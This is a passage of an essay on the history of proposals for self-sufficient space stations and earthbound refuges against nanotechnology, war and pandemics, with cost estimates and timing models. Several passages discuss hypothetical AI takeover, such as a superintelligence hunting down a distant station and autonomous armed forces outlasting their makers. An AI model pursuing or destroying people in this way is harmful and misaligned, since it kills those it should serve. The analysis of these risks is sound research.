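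Trade might also do less to keep the peace. According to *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), countries that can make everything at home have less reason to stay on good terms with their neighbours.

These are good reasons to expect a war, but Gubrud gives less support to Yudkowsky's belief that it would leave nobody alive. He accepted that someone could build a germ that kills people with particular genes, but thought it would be useless against an enemy whose weapons didn't need people to run them. In the war he described, each side tries to destroy the other's weapons, and people die because they are in the way. He also thought assemblers could dig deep shelters with sealed life support for a whole population, perhaps within days.

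The most frightening possibility Gubrud raised was that governments could use assemblers to build millions of nuclear warheads, since nanomachines might be sensitive to radiation. Some of these warheads could be meant to poison whole regions. This seems at least as plausible a way to kill everyone as grey goo. He proposed a treaty against weapons in space, mutual inspection and eventually a single international security system.

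### Whether anyone can build an assembler

All of this assumes that assemblers are possible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought they were not. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he raised two objections, known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a reaction, he argued, a machine would have to hold all the atoms around the reaction site, and there isn't room for that many fingers, because they are made of atoms too. He said the atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine couldn't release them where it wanted.

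Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes build precise molecules without them, and he expected an assembler to do the same. In a published exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal, and asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. He didn't think pushing two molecules together would usually produce the desired reaction. Drexler's proposal was to work without water and use machinery to guide the molecules. That answers the objection about fingers, but only experiments could show how many useful reactions work that way.

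Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, whether manufacturers could make materials and devices from molecules that assemble themselves. The council's committee held a workshop in 2005 and chose to examine a broader question as well, whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. As the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) explains, molecules that assemble themselves can already make materials and simple devices, but errors accumulate in anything complicated. If each step fails with probability $p$ and a single error ruins the product, the chance of a good copy after $n$ steps is

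$$(1-p)^n.$$

A replicator of Freitas's size needs at least 70 million steps if it places one atom at a time. With one error in a million steps, a typical copy would contain about 70 errors. Even with one error in 100 million steps, only half the copies would be perfect. A real design could tolerate some errors or correct them, as living cells do, but this would make it more complicated.

The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, and it did not call assemblers impossible. But it found that building them would require tools nobody could yet make. It compared his arguments with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, published 54 years before the first satellite reached orbit. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and asked for experiments. Foresight Institute's *National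 Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed the report as "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC".

As of October 2026, no general-purpose assembler exists, although the forecast dates of 2010 and 2015 have passed. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Phoenix as having "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades (by 2033), and perhaps in ten years (by 2013). People close to the field have since become more cautious. Around 2017, Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, wrote with colleagues that the most advanced stage was still "decades in the future".

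Researchers have made more progress with a narrower kind of atomic precision. In 2004 an Australian group used the tip of a microscope to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put single phosphorus atoms into the silicon at those places. A company in Sydney now builds experimental quantum processors with this method, but the equipment can't copy itself. The National Research Council calculated that if chipmakers kept halving the width of their circuits every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, in the mid-2040s. They would still be drawing patterns on a surface, which is far from being able to build any object to order.

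So far, the delay has removed both the danger that the stations were meant for and the cheap way of building them. The replicators that people can already modify are living organisms, which raise different questions for a refuge.

### Four things a station might have to outlast

The old forecasts of molecular nanotechnology may only have been too early. If it does arrive, a station's survival will depend on whether the threat can reach it.

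Mindless replicators confined to Earth are the easiest for a station to survive. An object has to reach about 11 kilometres a second to escape the Earth's gravity. Freitas thought that sophisticated replicators might join into larger flying bodies and reach 1 kilometre a second at most, which would give them less than 1 per cent of the energy needed to escape. The Lifeboat Foundation agrees that grey goo could not launch itself, but wants colonies as far away as possible because a meteor strike might throw some of it into space, since rocks from Mars have landed on Earth. A strike of that size soon after an outbreak is extremely unlikely.

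An underground shelter might protect people from replicators nearly as well as a station. Freitas pointed out that rock contains almost no energy replicators could use. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while a cubic metre of nanomachines would need at least 100,000 watts. The replicators wouldn't use up the air either, because burning all living matter would take only about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen. People in a sealed mine would also have Earth's gravity, plenty of water and air they could filter, which is more than Mars offers. But unlike people on a station, they would have to stop the replicators from eating through the door.

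Replicators could reach a station if its crew carried them aboard. The Lifeboat Foundation would screen everyone strictly before departure, and it gives as one reason to launch early that a person is easier to search than a biosphere, though it adds that "easier is not the same as easy". In Freitas's airborne replicator scenario, by the time existing instruments could detect the replicators, each person would have about 10,000 in the lungs, weighing less than two billionths of a gram in total. A crew of 300 would carry 3 million. If one is enough to start an outbreak on board, the screening can miss no more than about one in 60 million for the station to have a 95 per cent chance of being clean. Plants, seeds and soil would need the same screening.

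Quarantine would reveal a simple replicator. One that doubles every 1,000 seconds whenever it finds food would grow from a single tiny machine to a kilogram in about 16 hours, so a few days in a separate module would be enough to detect it, though it might kill whoever was inside. But one designed as a weapon could lie dormant until the crew had moved in. The only dependable safeguard is to leave before anyone has built a replicator. This favours the colony Yudkowsky described in March 1999 over the stations in his plan, whose crews would leave after nanotechnology arrived. Even an early crew would have to be very careful about admitting anyone who came later.

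A crew that leaves in time may still be attacked with missiles. Gubrud called it "unrealistic fantasy" to hope to escape into space before the people on Earth blew themselves up. He thought war would follow the settlers into space and "may target them first", because they would be seizing territory that rival states also wanted. A small crew could be a target even if it claimed no asteroids. Yudkowsky wanted the crew to have its own nanotechnology laboratory, which would let it found a new civilisation. If arsenals can double every 15 minutes, anyone with such a laboratory is a potential rival, so a country at war would have a reason to destroy the station.

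Distance gives the crew time to respond to an attack. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, a much later interview with Rob Wiblin, Sandberg, who had joined the goo debates of 1997, argues that a missile fired at Mars would take months to arrive, and the people there could use that time to move away. He concludes that defenders have the advantage once they have spread out far enough. A station floating in space would need little fuel to move away. If a 3,000-tonne station changed its speed by 1 metre a second when the missile was launched, after six months it would be roughly 16,000 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been, which is more than the width of the Earth. This would take only about a tonne of rocket fuel.

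But the missile may also be able to steer, and because it is lighter, it needs far less fuel to make the same correction. A base dug into the Moon or Mars can't move, though rock would give it some protection. Sandberg sees no such advantage in Earth orbit, where lasers, missiles and debris are all close and everything is moving fast. Gubrud also thought that distant settlements would eventually be out of reach of a first strike. Both arguments apply better to a surprise attack than to an attacker willing to keep trying for years.

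An intelligent pursuer could keep trying to reach the station. Sandberg warns that better ways of travelling might make a whole solar system easy to reach, and that several hostile parties would then find it hard to share one. A pursuer in control of the Earth could take its time developing such transport, with a planet's worth of material against the station's few thousand tonnes, so the station would again be vulnerable.

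If the pursuer is a government that has won the war, people are still alive on Earth, so humanity doesn't depend on the station. The station matters most when the pursuer isn't human. Gubrud expected advanced AI to produce armed forces that could run themselves, and such forces might keep following their last orders after everyone who gave them was dead. A distant crew might outlast these forces if the forces couldn't adapt to new circumstances. The crew's chances would be much worse against the kind of superintelligence den Otter described in 1999, which would keep inventing new ways to reach the station.

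## 2001 to 2002: build the station or build the AI first

Yudkowsky didn't think a station could hide from a superintelligence. In June 1999 another member of the Extropians list wrote that it might be nice to get into space before the Singularity and observe it from afar. Yudkowsky replied that there was no safe distance: "The next galaxy isn't far enough." He reasoned that some alien species must have been cautious enough to try this, and if it had worked, their descendants would have spread through the universe and reached Earth by now. This proves little, since there may be no aliens. He thought it would be less absurd for humanity to stay on Earth and run the AI in the asteroid belt.

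Three years later, a member who posted as Spudboy100 imagined opponents of AI escaping in a plutonium-powered starship at under 1 per cent of the speed of light. They would lose to a superintelligence even with a hundred years' start, because they would have to stop for repairs. In fact, a pursuer travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would catch them within about 11 years even if they never stopped, because after a century they would be less than one light year away. Eugen Leitl, another member, agreed that "you can't outrun a Singularity".

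Yudkowsky still thought that colonies would help against other dangers, but he expected AI to do more good. On 2 August 2001 he wrote that a species with self-sufficient colonies, especially outside Earth orbit, would be significantly less vulnerable to several existential risks, including "bioplagues or nanotechnological warfare", though it might still suffer extreme casualties. By then he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which worked on AI, and his plan of 2000 had already ranked a brute-force seed AI above the stations.

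### The order of technologies

Bostrom (2002) published a general argument for this ranking in *Existential Risks*. He doubted that governments could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, especially one that needs no rare materials or big factories. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He used the term "differential technological development" for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them.

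He expected a destructive replicator to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so there would be a period of vulnerability between the two. A superintelligence would shorten that period by speeding up work on nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make a later superintelligence safe. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what", and if they faced them early, they would have its help with everything else. Yudkowsky had made much the same comparison in *Creating Friendly AI*.

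Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Let $p$ be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone when it arrives, $h$ the yearly risk of extinction while nanotechnology has no adequate defence, and $V$ the number of years that this lasts. The chance of surviving both dangers is

$$(1-p)\,e^{-hV}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 30 per cent and $h$ is 2 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first and the vulnerable period lasts ten years, humanity has a 57 per cent chance of surviving. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the period to one year, the chance is 69 per cent. The 30 per cent risk from superintelligence applies in both cases, so it doesn't affect which order is better.

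The argument is weaker if waiting makes superintelligence safer. Researchers who survived nanotechnology could spend ten extra years working out how to give an AI good goals. In this example, the two orders would be equally good if the delay reduced $p$ from 30 per cent to about 16 per cent. Whether to hurry therefore depends on how hard it is to build a friendly AI and how much the extra time would help.

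Bostrom noted one main exception. Someone might think it's important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds instead of programming an AI. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so in that case it might be better to have nanotechnology first.

He also considered what to do if a laboratory built an assembler before anyone had a defence. He wanted nations to restrict its use and monitor one another until reliable countermeasures were in place. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should threaten force and, in the extreme case, strike first. His list of programmes against particular risks included surveys of nearby asteroids, outside review of hazardous physics experiments and preparations for pandemics, but no refuge. A station would be insurance in case the restrictions and monitoring failed. It would also be hard to reconcile with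 them, since the monitoring is supposed to prevent anyone from having an assembler beyond the reach of inspectors, as the station's crew would.

### "I don't know how to do this yet"

Yudkowsky later decided that he had accepted the case for hurrying too easily. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled arguing in 1997 or 1998 that hard walls wouldn't stop hostile nanotechnology. By the end of that debate he had realised that the survival of intelligent life was at risk, and he decided to develop AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He admitted that he had been planning to do this anyway. He had found a new reason for the plan without asking whether the plan was still a good one.

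At first he hadn't considered that the AI itself might be the disaster. In another essay from the same series, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he explained that in 1997 he had thought any mind that understood what was right would be compelled to do it. On that view, a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, so a faster AI project was a safer one.

Yudkowsky gave up the rush in late 2002. He writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals, worked out what they would really have done, and saw that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him. He concluded that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet". Even after accepting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he had still believed that if humanity survived, the intelligence explosion would follow and produce an AI too smart to go wrong.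 The plan's promise that survivors would reach the Singularity "sooner or later" had depended on the same belief.

If a friendly AI takes decades to design instead of a few years, nanotechnology has more time to arrive first, which makes a station more likely to be needed. But less careful groups might build an unfriendly AI in the meantime, and a station would not protect anyone from it. A crew that outlived the Earth would also face a much harder research problem than Yudkowsky had supposed in 2000.

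He doesn't seem to have returned to the stations as a fallback. A reader commenting on the essay quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which he said he wanted other organisations to work on raising human intelligence. He offered them all his ideas if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year. The reader couldn't tell whether he wrote this before or after he changed his mind.

### The interval before AI

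People who expected a Singularity gradually paid less attention to space colonies. They reasoned that if the first superintelligence was hostile, it would kill the colonists along with everyone else. If it was friendly, they thought, it would protect the people on Earth and could build far better spacecraft than any human engineer for those who still wanted to leave.

This is a good argument about the time after superintelligence arrives, but it doesn't apply to the time before, when nanotechnology or an engineered disease might kill everyone on Earth. A colony that was already independent could save the species then, whichever kind of AI people would otherwise have built. The value of a survival station is therefore in the period between the first technology that can kill everyone and the first superintelligence.

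Let $N$ be the year in which the dangerous technology arrives, $A$ the year of the first superintelligence and $R$ the year in which the station can survive alone. The station then offers protection for

$$T=A-\max(N,R)$$

years, or for none if the result is negative. The plan's best guesses were 2010 for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI, so a station that was ready by 2010 would have been useful for ten years. Samantha Atkins, a member of the list who opposed the idea, estimated in July 2002 that it would take at least a decade or two to reach the asteroid belt "in a serious way". If builders had started that year and needed one decade, their station would have been useful for eight years. If they had needed two, they would have finished in 2022, two years too late. Atkins thought that without nanotechnology a real migration would take many decades.

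How much the station helps in those years depends on the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth. If that risk is 1 per cent, there is about a 1 in 10 chance of such a catastrophe in ten years. If the crew then has an even chance of surviving and rebuilding, the station improves humanity's prospects by about 5 percentage points. In a one-year interval it would add only half a point. At that level of risk, the station matters much only if the interval lasts about a decade after the station is finished. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, the station adds about 5 points in a single year.

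Yudkowsky instead expected most of the danger to come at the beginning. He had guessed that military goo would appear three months after nanotechnology. If so, a station finished a year after nanotechnology would probably be too late, even if superintelligence were still thirty years away. The builders would need a long time to work before nanotechnology arrived, and they would have to raise money without a disaster to point to.

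The survivors would also need a station that lasted much longer than the interval, because nobody on Earth would be left to build an AI in 2020.

In February 2002, Samantha Atkins told a fellow member who liked the idea of space colonies that they would not solve the problem, since "all the possibilities of disaster go with you", and that building them would distract people from the real problem (Atkins 2002). The first point is right about a single colony with an assembler on board, but if there were several colonies far apart, the others could survive an accident in one. The second depends on whose time and money the colonies use. Few rocket engineers would otherwise have been designing seed AIs, but a donor might well have had to choose between funding colonies and funding AI.

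### Sandberg's timing model

In July 2002 a member who posted as spike66 asked what chance people had of reaching another star and surviving there, using existing technology and a dozen fortunes the size of Bill Gates's. Many rich people didn't believe in the Singularity, but he thought a frightening attack with nanotechnology might persuade them to pay for a spaceship. Atkins put the chances at "almost zero". She thought it made more sense to camp in the asteroid belt until people had more know-how and things on Earth had perhaps calmed down. She also doubted that anyone could build enough ships in time after an attack had scared the investors.

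Sandberg's reply turned the discussion to timing. He listed three requirements: a way off the planet, self-sufficiency, and enough technical and cultural information to make the escape worthwhile. He considered the information fairly easy, because electronic media could already hold a large library. Getting off the planet looked hardest. Even with a cheap reusable rocket that could launch a kilogram for $1,000, he expected the price to come to "plenty of gates", where one gates was Bill Gates's fortune, roughly $50 billion at the time. The equipment for self-sufficiency would be extremely bulky, and the rocket would have to carry all of it.

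He expected technology to bring the cost down in stages. Early nanotechnology or robots run by early AI could make launches cheaper and build much of the equipment in space, which might bring the total down to about one gates. Replicating nanotechnology would lower the cost further. He didn't think anyone had to convince governments or the public, because "it only takes one such fortune/project". A paranoid business leader or a big foundation could pay for it.

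Suppose the cost is $C_0$ today and halves every $d$ years, and the largest fortune anyone will spend is $F$. The project becomes affordable after

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{C_0}{F}$$

years. If it costs twelve fortunes at first and the price halves every five years, one fortune is enough after about 18 years. The founders then need time to build and test everything. If that takes 15 years, they leave 33 years from now, and they escape only if the threat takes longer than that to arrive.

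The inventions that would make escape cheaper would also create the danger. Sandberg wrote that each threat is "the gateway" to an even cheaper project. With full nanotechnology and AI, escape would cost very little, but staying on Earth long enough to arrange it would probably be very dangerous. He had noticed in 1997 that Yudkowsky's evacuation needed nanotechnology to save people from nanotechnology. Now he thought people might be able to escape during a period when machines could already build a base but couldn't yet destroy the world. He thought somebody should study that period in more detail, starting from NASA's old design for a self-copying Moon base and existing plans for Mars colonies. The model's weak point is that this period might be too short to be useful, and he didn't estimate how long it would last.

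His practical advice doesn't depend on the answer. He recommended working first on the technologies that take longest to test and deploy, such as launchers and self-sufficiency, even if the flight was decades away, since "it is good to have reliable parts". Suppose 12 of the 15 years of preparation in the example above are for testing. If engineers do the tests while they wait for the price to fall, the crew can leave after 21 years instead of 33, which design-ahead alone can't achieve.

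It makes sense to put off buying the habitat, because a richer world will be able to do the same work for less. That is a poor reason to delay the tests, which are much cheaper and take the same number of years whenever they begin.

Reliable parts would not solve the problem of specialists that Brown had raised in 1999. In the same week, Sandberg said that starting a new society elsewhere works best for people with simple technology, because moving away cuts settlers off from the larger economy.

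### What a launch costs in 2026

Engineers have made more progress on launchers than on life support, no doubt because launchers have other paying customers. Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*, using figures from SpaceX's 2026 share prospectus, gives a historical average of about $18,500 per kilogram to low Earth orbit. The first version of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket reduced this to about $2,700, and the larger Falcon Heavy to about $1,400, which is close to what Sandberg assumed.

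Those figures may understate launch costs. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a July 2018 NASA paper on launch costs among its sources, so the numbers could be eight years old. The blog Live in the Future gives a price of $150 million for a Falcon Heavy launch that carries the maximum 63,800 kilograms and does not recover the rocket. That is about $2,350 per kilogram. At $1,400 per kilogram, launching the same load would cost $89 million.

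Customers in 2026 pay more than $1,400 per kilogram. A whole Falcon 9 costs $74 million, up from about $70 million, according to Mean CEO's *Rocket Report*, a blog post that relays reporting by Ars Technica. At the rocket's maximum load of 22,800 kilograms, that is about $3,250 per kilogram. Customers who share a rocket to launch small satellites pay more than twice as much per kilogram. New Space Economy quotes SpaceX's published price as $350,000 for the first 50 kilograms and $7,000 for each kilogram after that. The $1,000 per kilogram that Sandberg assumed in 2002 for a "near-term launcher" would be roughly $1,800 in 2026 money, so a full Falcon 9 costs a little under twice what he assumed.

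Starship, SpaceX's fully reusable rocket, could make launches much cheaper. Live in the Future calculates a price of $600 to $900 per kilogram, based on a $90 million launch that carries 100 to 150 tonnes. SatNews' *Projected Starship Cost Collapse Redefines Low Earth Orbit Infrastructure Economics* (2026) reports that investment banks expect SpaceX's own cost to fall towards $100 per kilogram, though the company does not have to pass all of the savings on to customers. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) notes that SpaceX listed delays to Starship first among the risks it described to investors.

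To see what these prices mean for a station, suppose that each person needs 50 tonnes of habitat, machinery and supplies. That is not generous for a crew that will never get another delivery. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and normally houses seven people, which is 60 tonnes each, and it would soon fail without deliveries. The table uses two of the population estimates from 1999 and later, the 110 settlers of the Mars labour model and the 100,000 people that den Otter accepted for the sake of argument.

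| Price per kilogram | 110 people (5,500 tonnes) | 100,000 people (5 million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 (shared Falcon 9) | $38.5 billion | $35 trillion |
| $3,250 (full Falcon 9) | $17.9 billion | $16.3 trillion |
| $1,000 (Sandberg's assumption) | $5.5 billion | $5 trillion |
| $600 (full Starship at $90 million) | $3.3 billion | $3 trillion |
| $100 (banks' projection) | $550 million | $500 billion |

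At Sandberg's price, launching the small crew would cost about a tenth of a gates, and launching the large one a hundred gates. The size of the population affects the launch cost more than the choice of rocket does. Going from 110 people to 100,000 multiplies the bill by about 900, while going from a full Falcon 9 to the banks' most optimistic price for Starship divides it by about 30. A single rich person could have paid for the launches in 2002 if den Otter was right that a few hundred people are enough, but nobody could have if Brown was right.

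These prices cover only the trip to low Earth orbit. Yudkowsky estimated in 1999 that a rocket that can put 500 tons into orbit can put only 100 tons on the Moon. At that ratio, the cost for 110 people at Sandberg's price rises from $5.5 billion to about $27.5 billion, unless they can make much of what they need from lunar rock.

The number of flights is a separate problem. Starship could take the small crew's 5,500 tonnes to orbit in 37 to 55 launches. The large colony would need 33,000 to 50,000 launches, or one a day for about 90 to 140 years. A thousand rockets making a few dozen flights each could do it much faster, but this would first require building the rockets and launch sites.

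One very rich person, SpaceX's chief executive Elon Musk, has a financial reason to try. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the shares promised to him will become his only if the company meets conditions that include a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Launching them into Earth orbit at 50 tonnes per person would cost $5 trillion, even at $100 per kilogram. The arrangement is close to what Sandberg had in mind when he wrote that one fortune would be enough, except that Musk gets these shares only after the colony exists, too late to help pay for building it.

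The habitat itself would cost extra. Airliners cost over $1,000 per kilogram, even though factories have been building them for decades. If a builder could make life support, greenhouses and machine tools for $1,000 per kilogram, the equipment for 110 people would cost another $5.5 billion, as much as launching it at Sandberg's price and ten times as much as launching it at $100 per kilogram.

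## 2002 to 2020: the Lifeboat Foundation and academic research on refuges

In 2002, Eric Klien set up the Lifeboat Foundation to arrange an escape from Earth. Sandberg wrote that same year that a single fortune might pay for one. Klien ran online dating services and had once planned a floating city in the Caribbean. According to the foundation's *Advisory Board*, he founded it in the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

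The Lifeboat Foundation's plan was close to Yudkowsky's, but the foundation had more confidence in shields. Its *FAQ* describes an "immune system" of sensors and defensive machines to stop bad uses of nanotechnology. In case that failed, the foundation wanted self-sustaining colonies on the Moon and in deep space, and sealed bunkers on Earth that would use much of the same technology. It also backed the Singularity Institute's proposal for friendly AI. Like Yudkowsky, it worried more about red goo than about accidents. It thought advanced nanotechnology might arrive by 2020 and that AI could become dangerous as early as 2035. If those dates were right, a station finished by 2020 would have been useful for fifteen years, compared with ten under Yudkowsky's dates.

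### Ark I

Dickey, Doehring and Globus, in *Ark I*, describe a station for 1,000 residents and 500 visitors. The residents would live in four wheels with a radius of 150 metres, each turning about 2.44 times a minute. The outward push in a spinning wheel is

$$a=\omega^2 r,$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of turning in radians per second and $r$ the distance from the centre. Here $\omega$ is 0.256, which gives 9.8 metres per second squared, the same as gravity on Earth. Each wheel would have its own nuclear reactor, thrusters and ecosystem, so that its 250 people could carry on indefinitely if the rest of the station were gone. Visitors would mostly stay in the weightless section that joins the wheels.

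The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ark I Design/Construction* specifies airtight apartments 7.5 metres square, each of which could serve as a temporary lifeboat if the hull failed. Builders would assemble them from a small set of mass-produced corners, edges and panels, so the station could carry fewer spares. The design gives more detail about doors and windows than about farms, although tests of sealed habitats on Earth suggest that supplying food and air is much harder than building walls.

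Dickey and colleagues chose an orbit 400 kilometres up, mainly for reasons that depend on Earth remaining habitable and inhabited. Supplies would be only hours away, tourists would pay for the view, and children raised at normal gravity could visit Earth. Gubrud and Sandberg, however, expected a war in space to be most dangerous in low orbit. Dickey and colleagues intended to move the station farther out later, where it would need protection from radiation, either from powerful magnetic fields or from ten tons of rock over every square metre of hull.

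The innermost rooms would have 0.7 of Earth's gravity, which puts them 105 metres from the centre. If the living quarters fill the space from there to the rim, the flat sides of the four wheels have an area of about 288,000 square metres and need 2.9 million tonnes of rock for shielding, or 2,900 tonnes per resident. Dickey and colleagues expected to get the rock from the Moon or from asteroids, so Ark I would need a mining industry in space before people could live in it safely far from Earth.

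The foundation had an interesting argument for why the residents wouldn't take their troubles with them. It claimed that, to be as likely to survive as a colony, Earth would need security six million times stricter. If each person has a chance $q$ of destroying the place where they live, a community of $n$ people survives with a chance of

$$(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at one in a million, a colony of 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving, while a planet of six billion has practically none. The arithmetic is right but assumes that a planet is as easy to destroy as a colony. A home-made bomb that could kill everyone in a wheel could not kill everyone in a town on Earth.

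### What the foundation built

Michael Dickey did most of the design and all of the artwork for Ark I while working full time at a pharmaceutical company, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Dickey*. The Oracle's *Group makes plans to explore life-like Earth on other planets* reported that Klien thought a launch wouldn't be feasible until at least 2020. In January 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation still said only that it had "begun design on Ark I".

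The bunkers got no further. Van Nedervelde, Wang and Wells presented them as a fallback if the foundation's shields against germs and nanotechnology failed, and imagined some as large as Biosphere 2, with children and schools. They asked for volunteers and promised to contact them if enough lived near one another. They also suggested better nails, stronger cement and tougher windows for ordinary houses, because people are unlikely to be in a backyard shelter when a bomb falls. They thought such measures could cut deaths from explosions and hurricanes by a factor of 10 to 50. This is ordinary civil defence, which could save many people in a nuclear war but would protect nobody from self-replicating nanotechnology that consumed the house itself.

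By late 2011 the foundation had raised more than half a million dollars and spent most of it on conferences and papers. Half a million dollars would pay to launch about 150 kilograms at the 2026 price per kilogram of a full Falcon 9.

Some people who liked the aim disliked the foundation's arguments for it. Patrick Salsbury, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, supported the idea of space arks, but in *lifeboat foundation overstating nanotech dangers* he objected to an early version of the FAQ that called grey goo "inevitable". He also doubted that frightening people was a good way to get them into space. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned down a seat on the scientific advisory board. In *Missing the boat*, he told Klien that he considered the risk of grey goo small, and that with events so unlikely nobody could say with confidence which protective measures would help.

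### A hundred people underground

Academic researchers studied which measures would help, and most focused on refuges on Earth rather than in space. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than those in space. Governments had already built elaborate bunkers for their leaders and were planning remote stores for crop seeds, but he knew of no self-sufficient, permanently occupied refuge meant to help humanity survive.

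Matheny took his crew size from the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that a refuge housing as few as 100 people would considerably improve humanity's chances. Fewer than 100 founders had populated the Americas, and the same was true of Polynesia. Matheny conceded that 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth but thought this was a small setback compared with extinction. His estimate is reasonable, since 100 people growing in number by half a per cent a year would become eight billion in about 3,600 years.

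Hanson argued that if the number of survivors varies widely between disasters, some disasters will leave close to the minimum humanity needs to recover, and a small refuge could then make the difference. He thought a hundred people couldn't support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so they would have to start by hunting and gathering, then redevelop farming and industry. He therefore suggested populating the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and stocking it with the tools they find useful.

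Brown had wanted hundreds of thousands of people because his colonists could not survive without machinery. Hanson needed only a hundred, since his survivors would eventually emerge into a world with air, water and food. People in space would have nothing to gather, so his figure can't be used for a survival station.

Karim Jebari, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, gave the most detailed design for a bunker of this size in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2014). He drew on the habits of safety engineers, who know that complicated systems fail in ways nobody predicted. An engineer who calculates that a bridge can carry 100 tons may limit it to 50, or even 10, without knowing what might go wrong. Engineers also add independent barriers, as a castle has both a moat and walls. Jebari thought humanity should have such a barrier against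 catastrophes nobody has yet imagined.

Jebari's refuge would house about 150 people, supposedly the number with whom one person can maintain stable relationships. It would sit underground, far from cities, with a small reactor, supplies for at least a few decades, indoor gardens, fish tanks and a store of frozen embryos. People would live there all the time, because a slow-acting germ might infect anyone who waited for an alarm before entering. Because few people would agree to spend their lives underground, he wanted to change the crew every year or so and quarantine newcomers for at least a few weeks.

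Even with quarantine, a crew change could let a germ into the refuge. Suppose a germ spreads for 60 days before anyone notices it, and quarantine lasts 28 days. A new crew that starts quarantine in the first 32 days of the outbreak would finish before anyone knew about the germ, and might carry it inside. With one crew change a year, the chance of starting quarantine in that window is about 9 per cent. Changing half the crew every six months would double that chance.

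Jebari also worried about outsiders trying to get in and residents wanting to leave to find their families. He suggested keeping the location secret, letting the crew seal the door from inside, and perhaps requiring a majority vote to open it. He also suggested a temporary lock that would close when the world's stock markets fell sharply. A crash without a catastrophe would then lock 150 people underground unnecessarily, which might make it harder to recruit the next crew.

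Jebari based the cost of a refuge in space on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which put a Moon base for four people at roughly $35 billion, plus $7.35 billion a year. He multiplied by 20 to get a colony of 80, which he took to be the smallest number of people from which humanity could continue. That came to $700 billion, plus about $150 billion a year. For the bunker, he pointed to an Ohio-class submarine, which carries a reactor and 155 people and cost $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the bunker would cost $20 billion, a thirty-fifth of the colony's construction cost.

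Neither figure is very good. A landing system for 4 people might work for 80 with few changes, so multiplying by 20 probably overstates the cost of the colony. A submarine grows no food and returns to port for supplies, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of living underground for decades. Still, the errors would have to be enormous for a Moon colony to be cheaper than a bunker. People in the bunker would also have the world's abandoned tools outside.

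### Submarines and islands

Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, set out what a refuge needs to keep people alive and let them rebuild. They wanted it to be isolated, self-sufficient and "surface-independent", meaning that nothing inside depends on conditions at the Earth's surface. Such a refuge can be underground, under water or in space.

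The Lifeboat Foundation had rejected the sea, saying that a colony there would have to withstand hundreds of atmospheres of pressure and that grey goo could reach it because the sea is part of the biosphere. The first objection applies only at great depth. Pressure rises by about one atmosphere every 10 metres, so a submarine at 200 metres has to withstand about 20 atmospheres, which navies have known how to do for decades.

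In *Aquatic Refuges for Surviving a Global Catastrophe* (2017), Alexey Turchin and Brian Green argued for using submarines as refuges. A nuclear submarine makes its own power, oxygen and fresh water, and its crew can stay isolated from a disease on land. Turchin and Green argued that this would be very cheap because existing submarines would need only small changes. They called refuges a "Plan B" and thought it better to remove a danger than to try to survive it.

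Food is the main limit. American submarine crews can stay under water for more than 90 days, but they would need nearly seven times as much food to wait out the 20-month outbreak that Freitas calculated. The foundation's second reason still holds, because replicators in the sea could attack the hull.

In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 20 island states by location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. Yudkowsky had also picked Australia, but as a likely survivor of a nuclear war. Its population of over 20 million is large enough even by Brown's standard, and nobody there would have to learn to live in a sealed habitat. But Australia can be a refuge from a pandemic only if it closes its borders in time, and it would not be a refuge from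 replicators that drift on the wind.

An island has the people and industry to rebuild, but it shares its air and water with the rest of the planet. A space station is physically separate from the planet, but its tiny population depends on machines it may be unable to replace.

### Beckstead's objection

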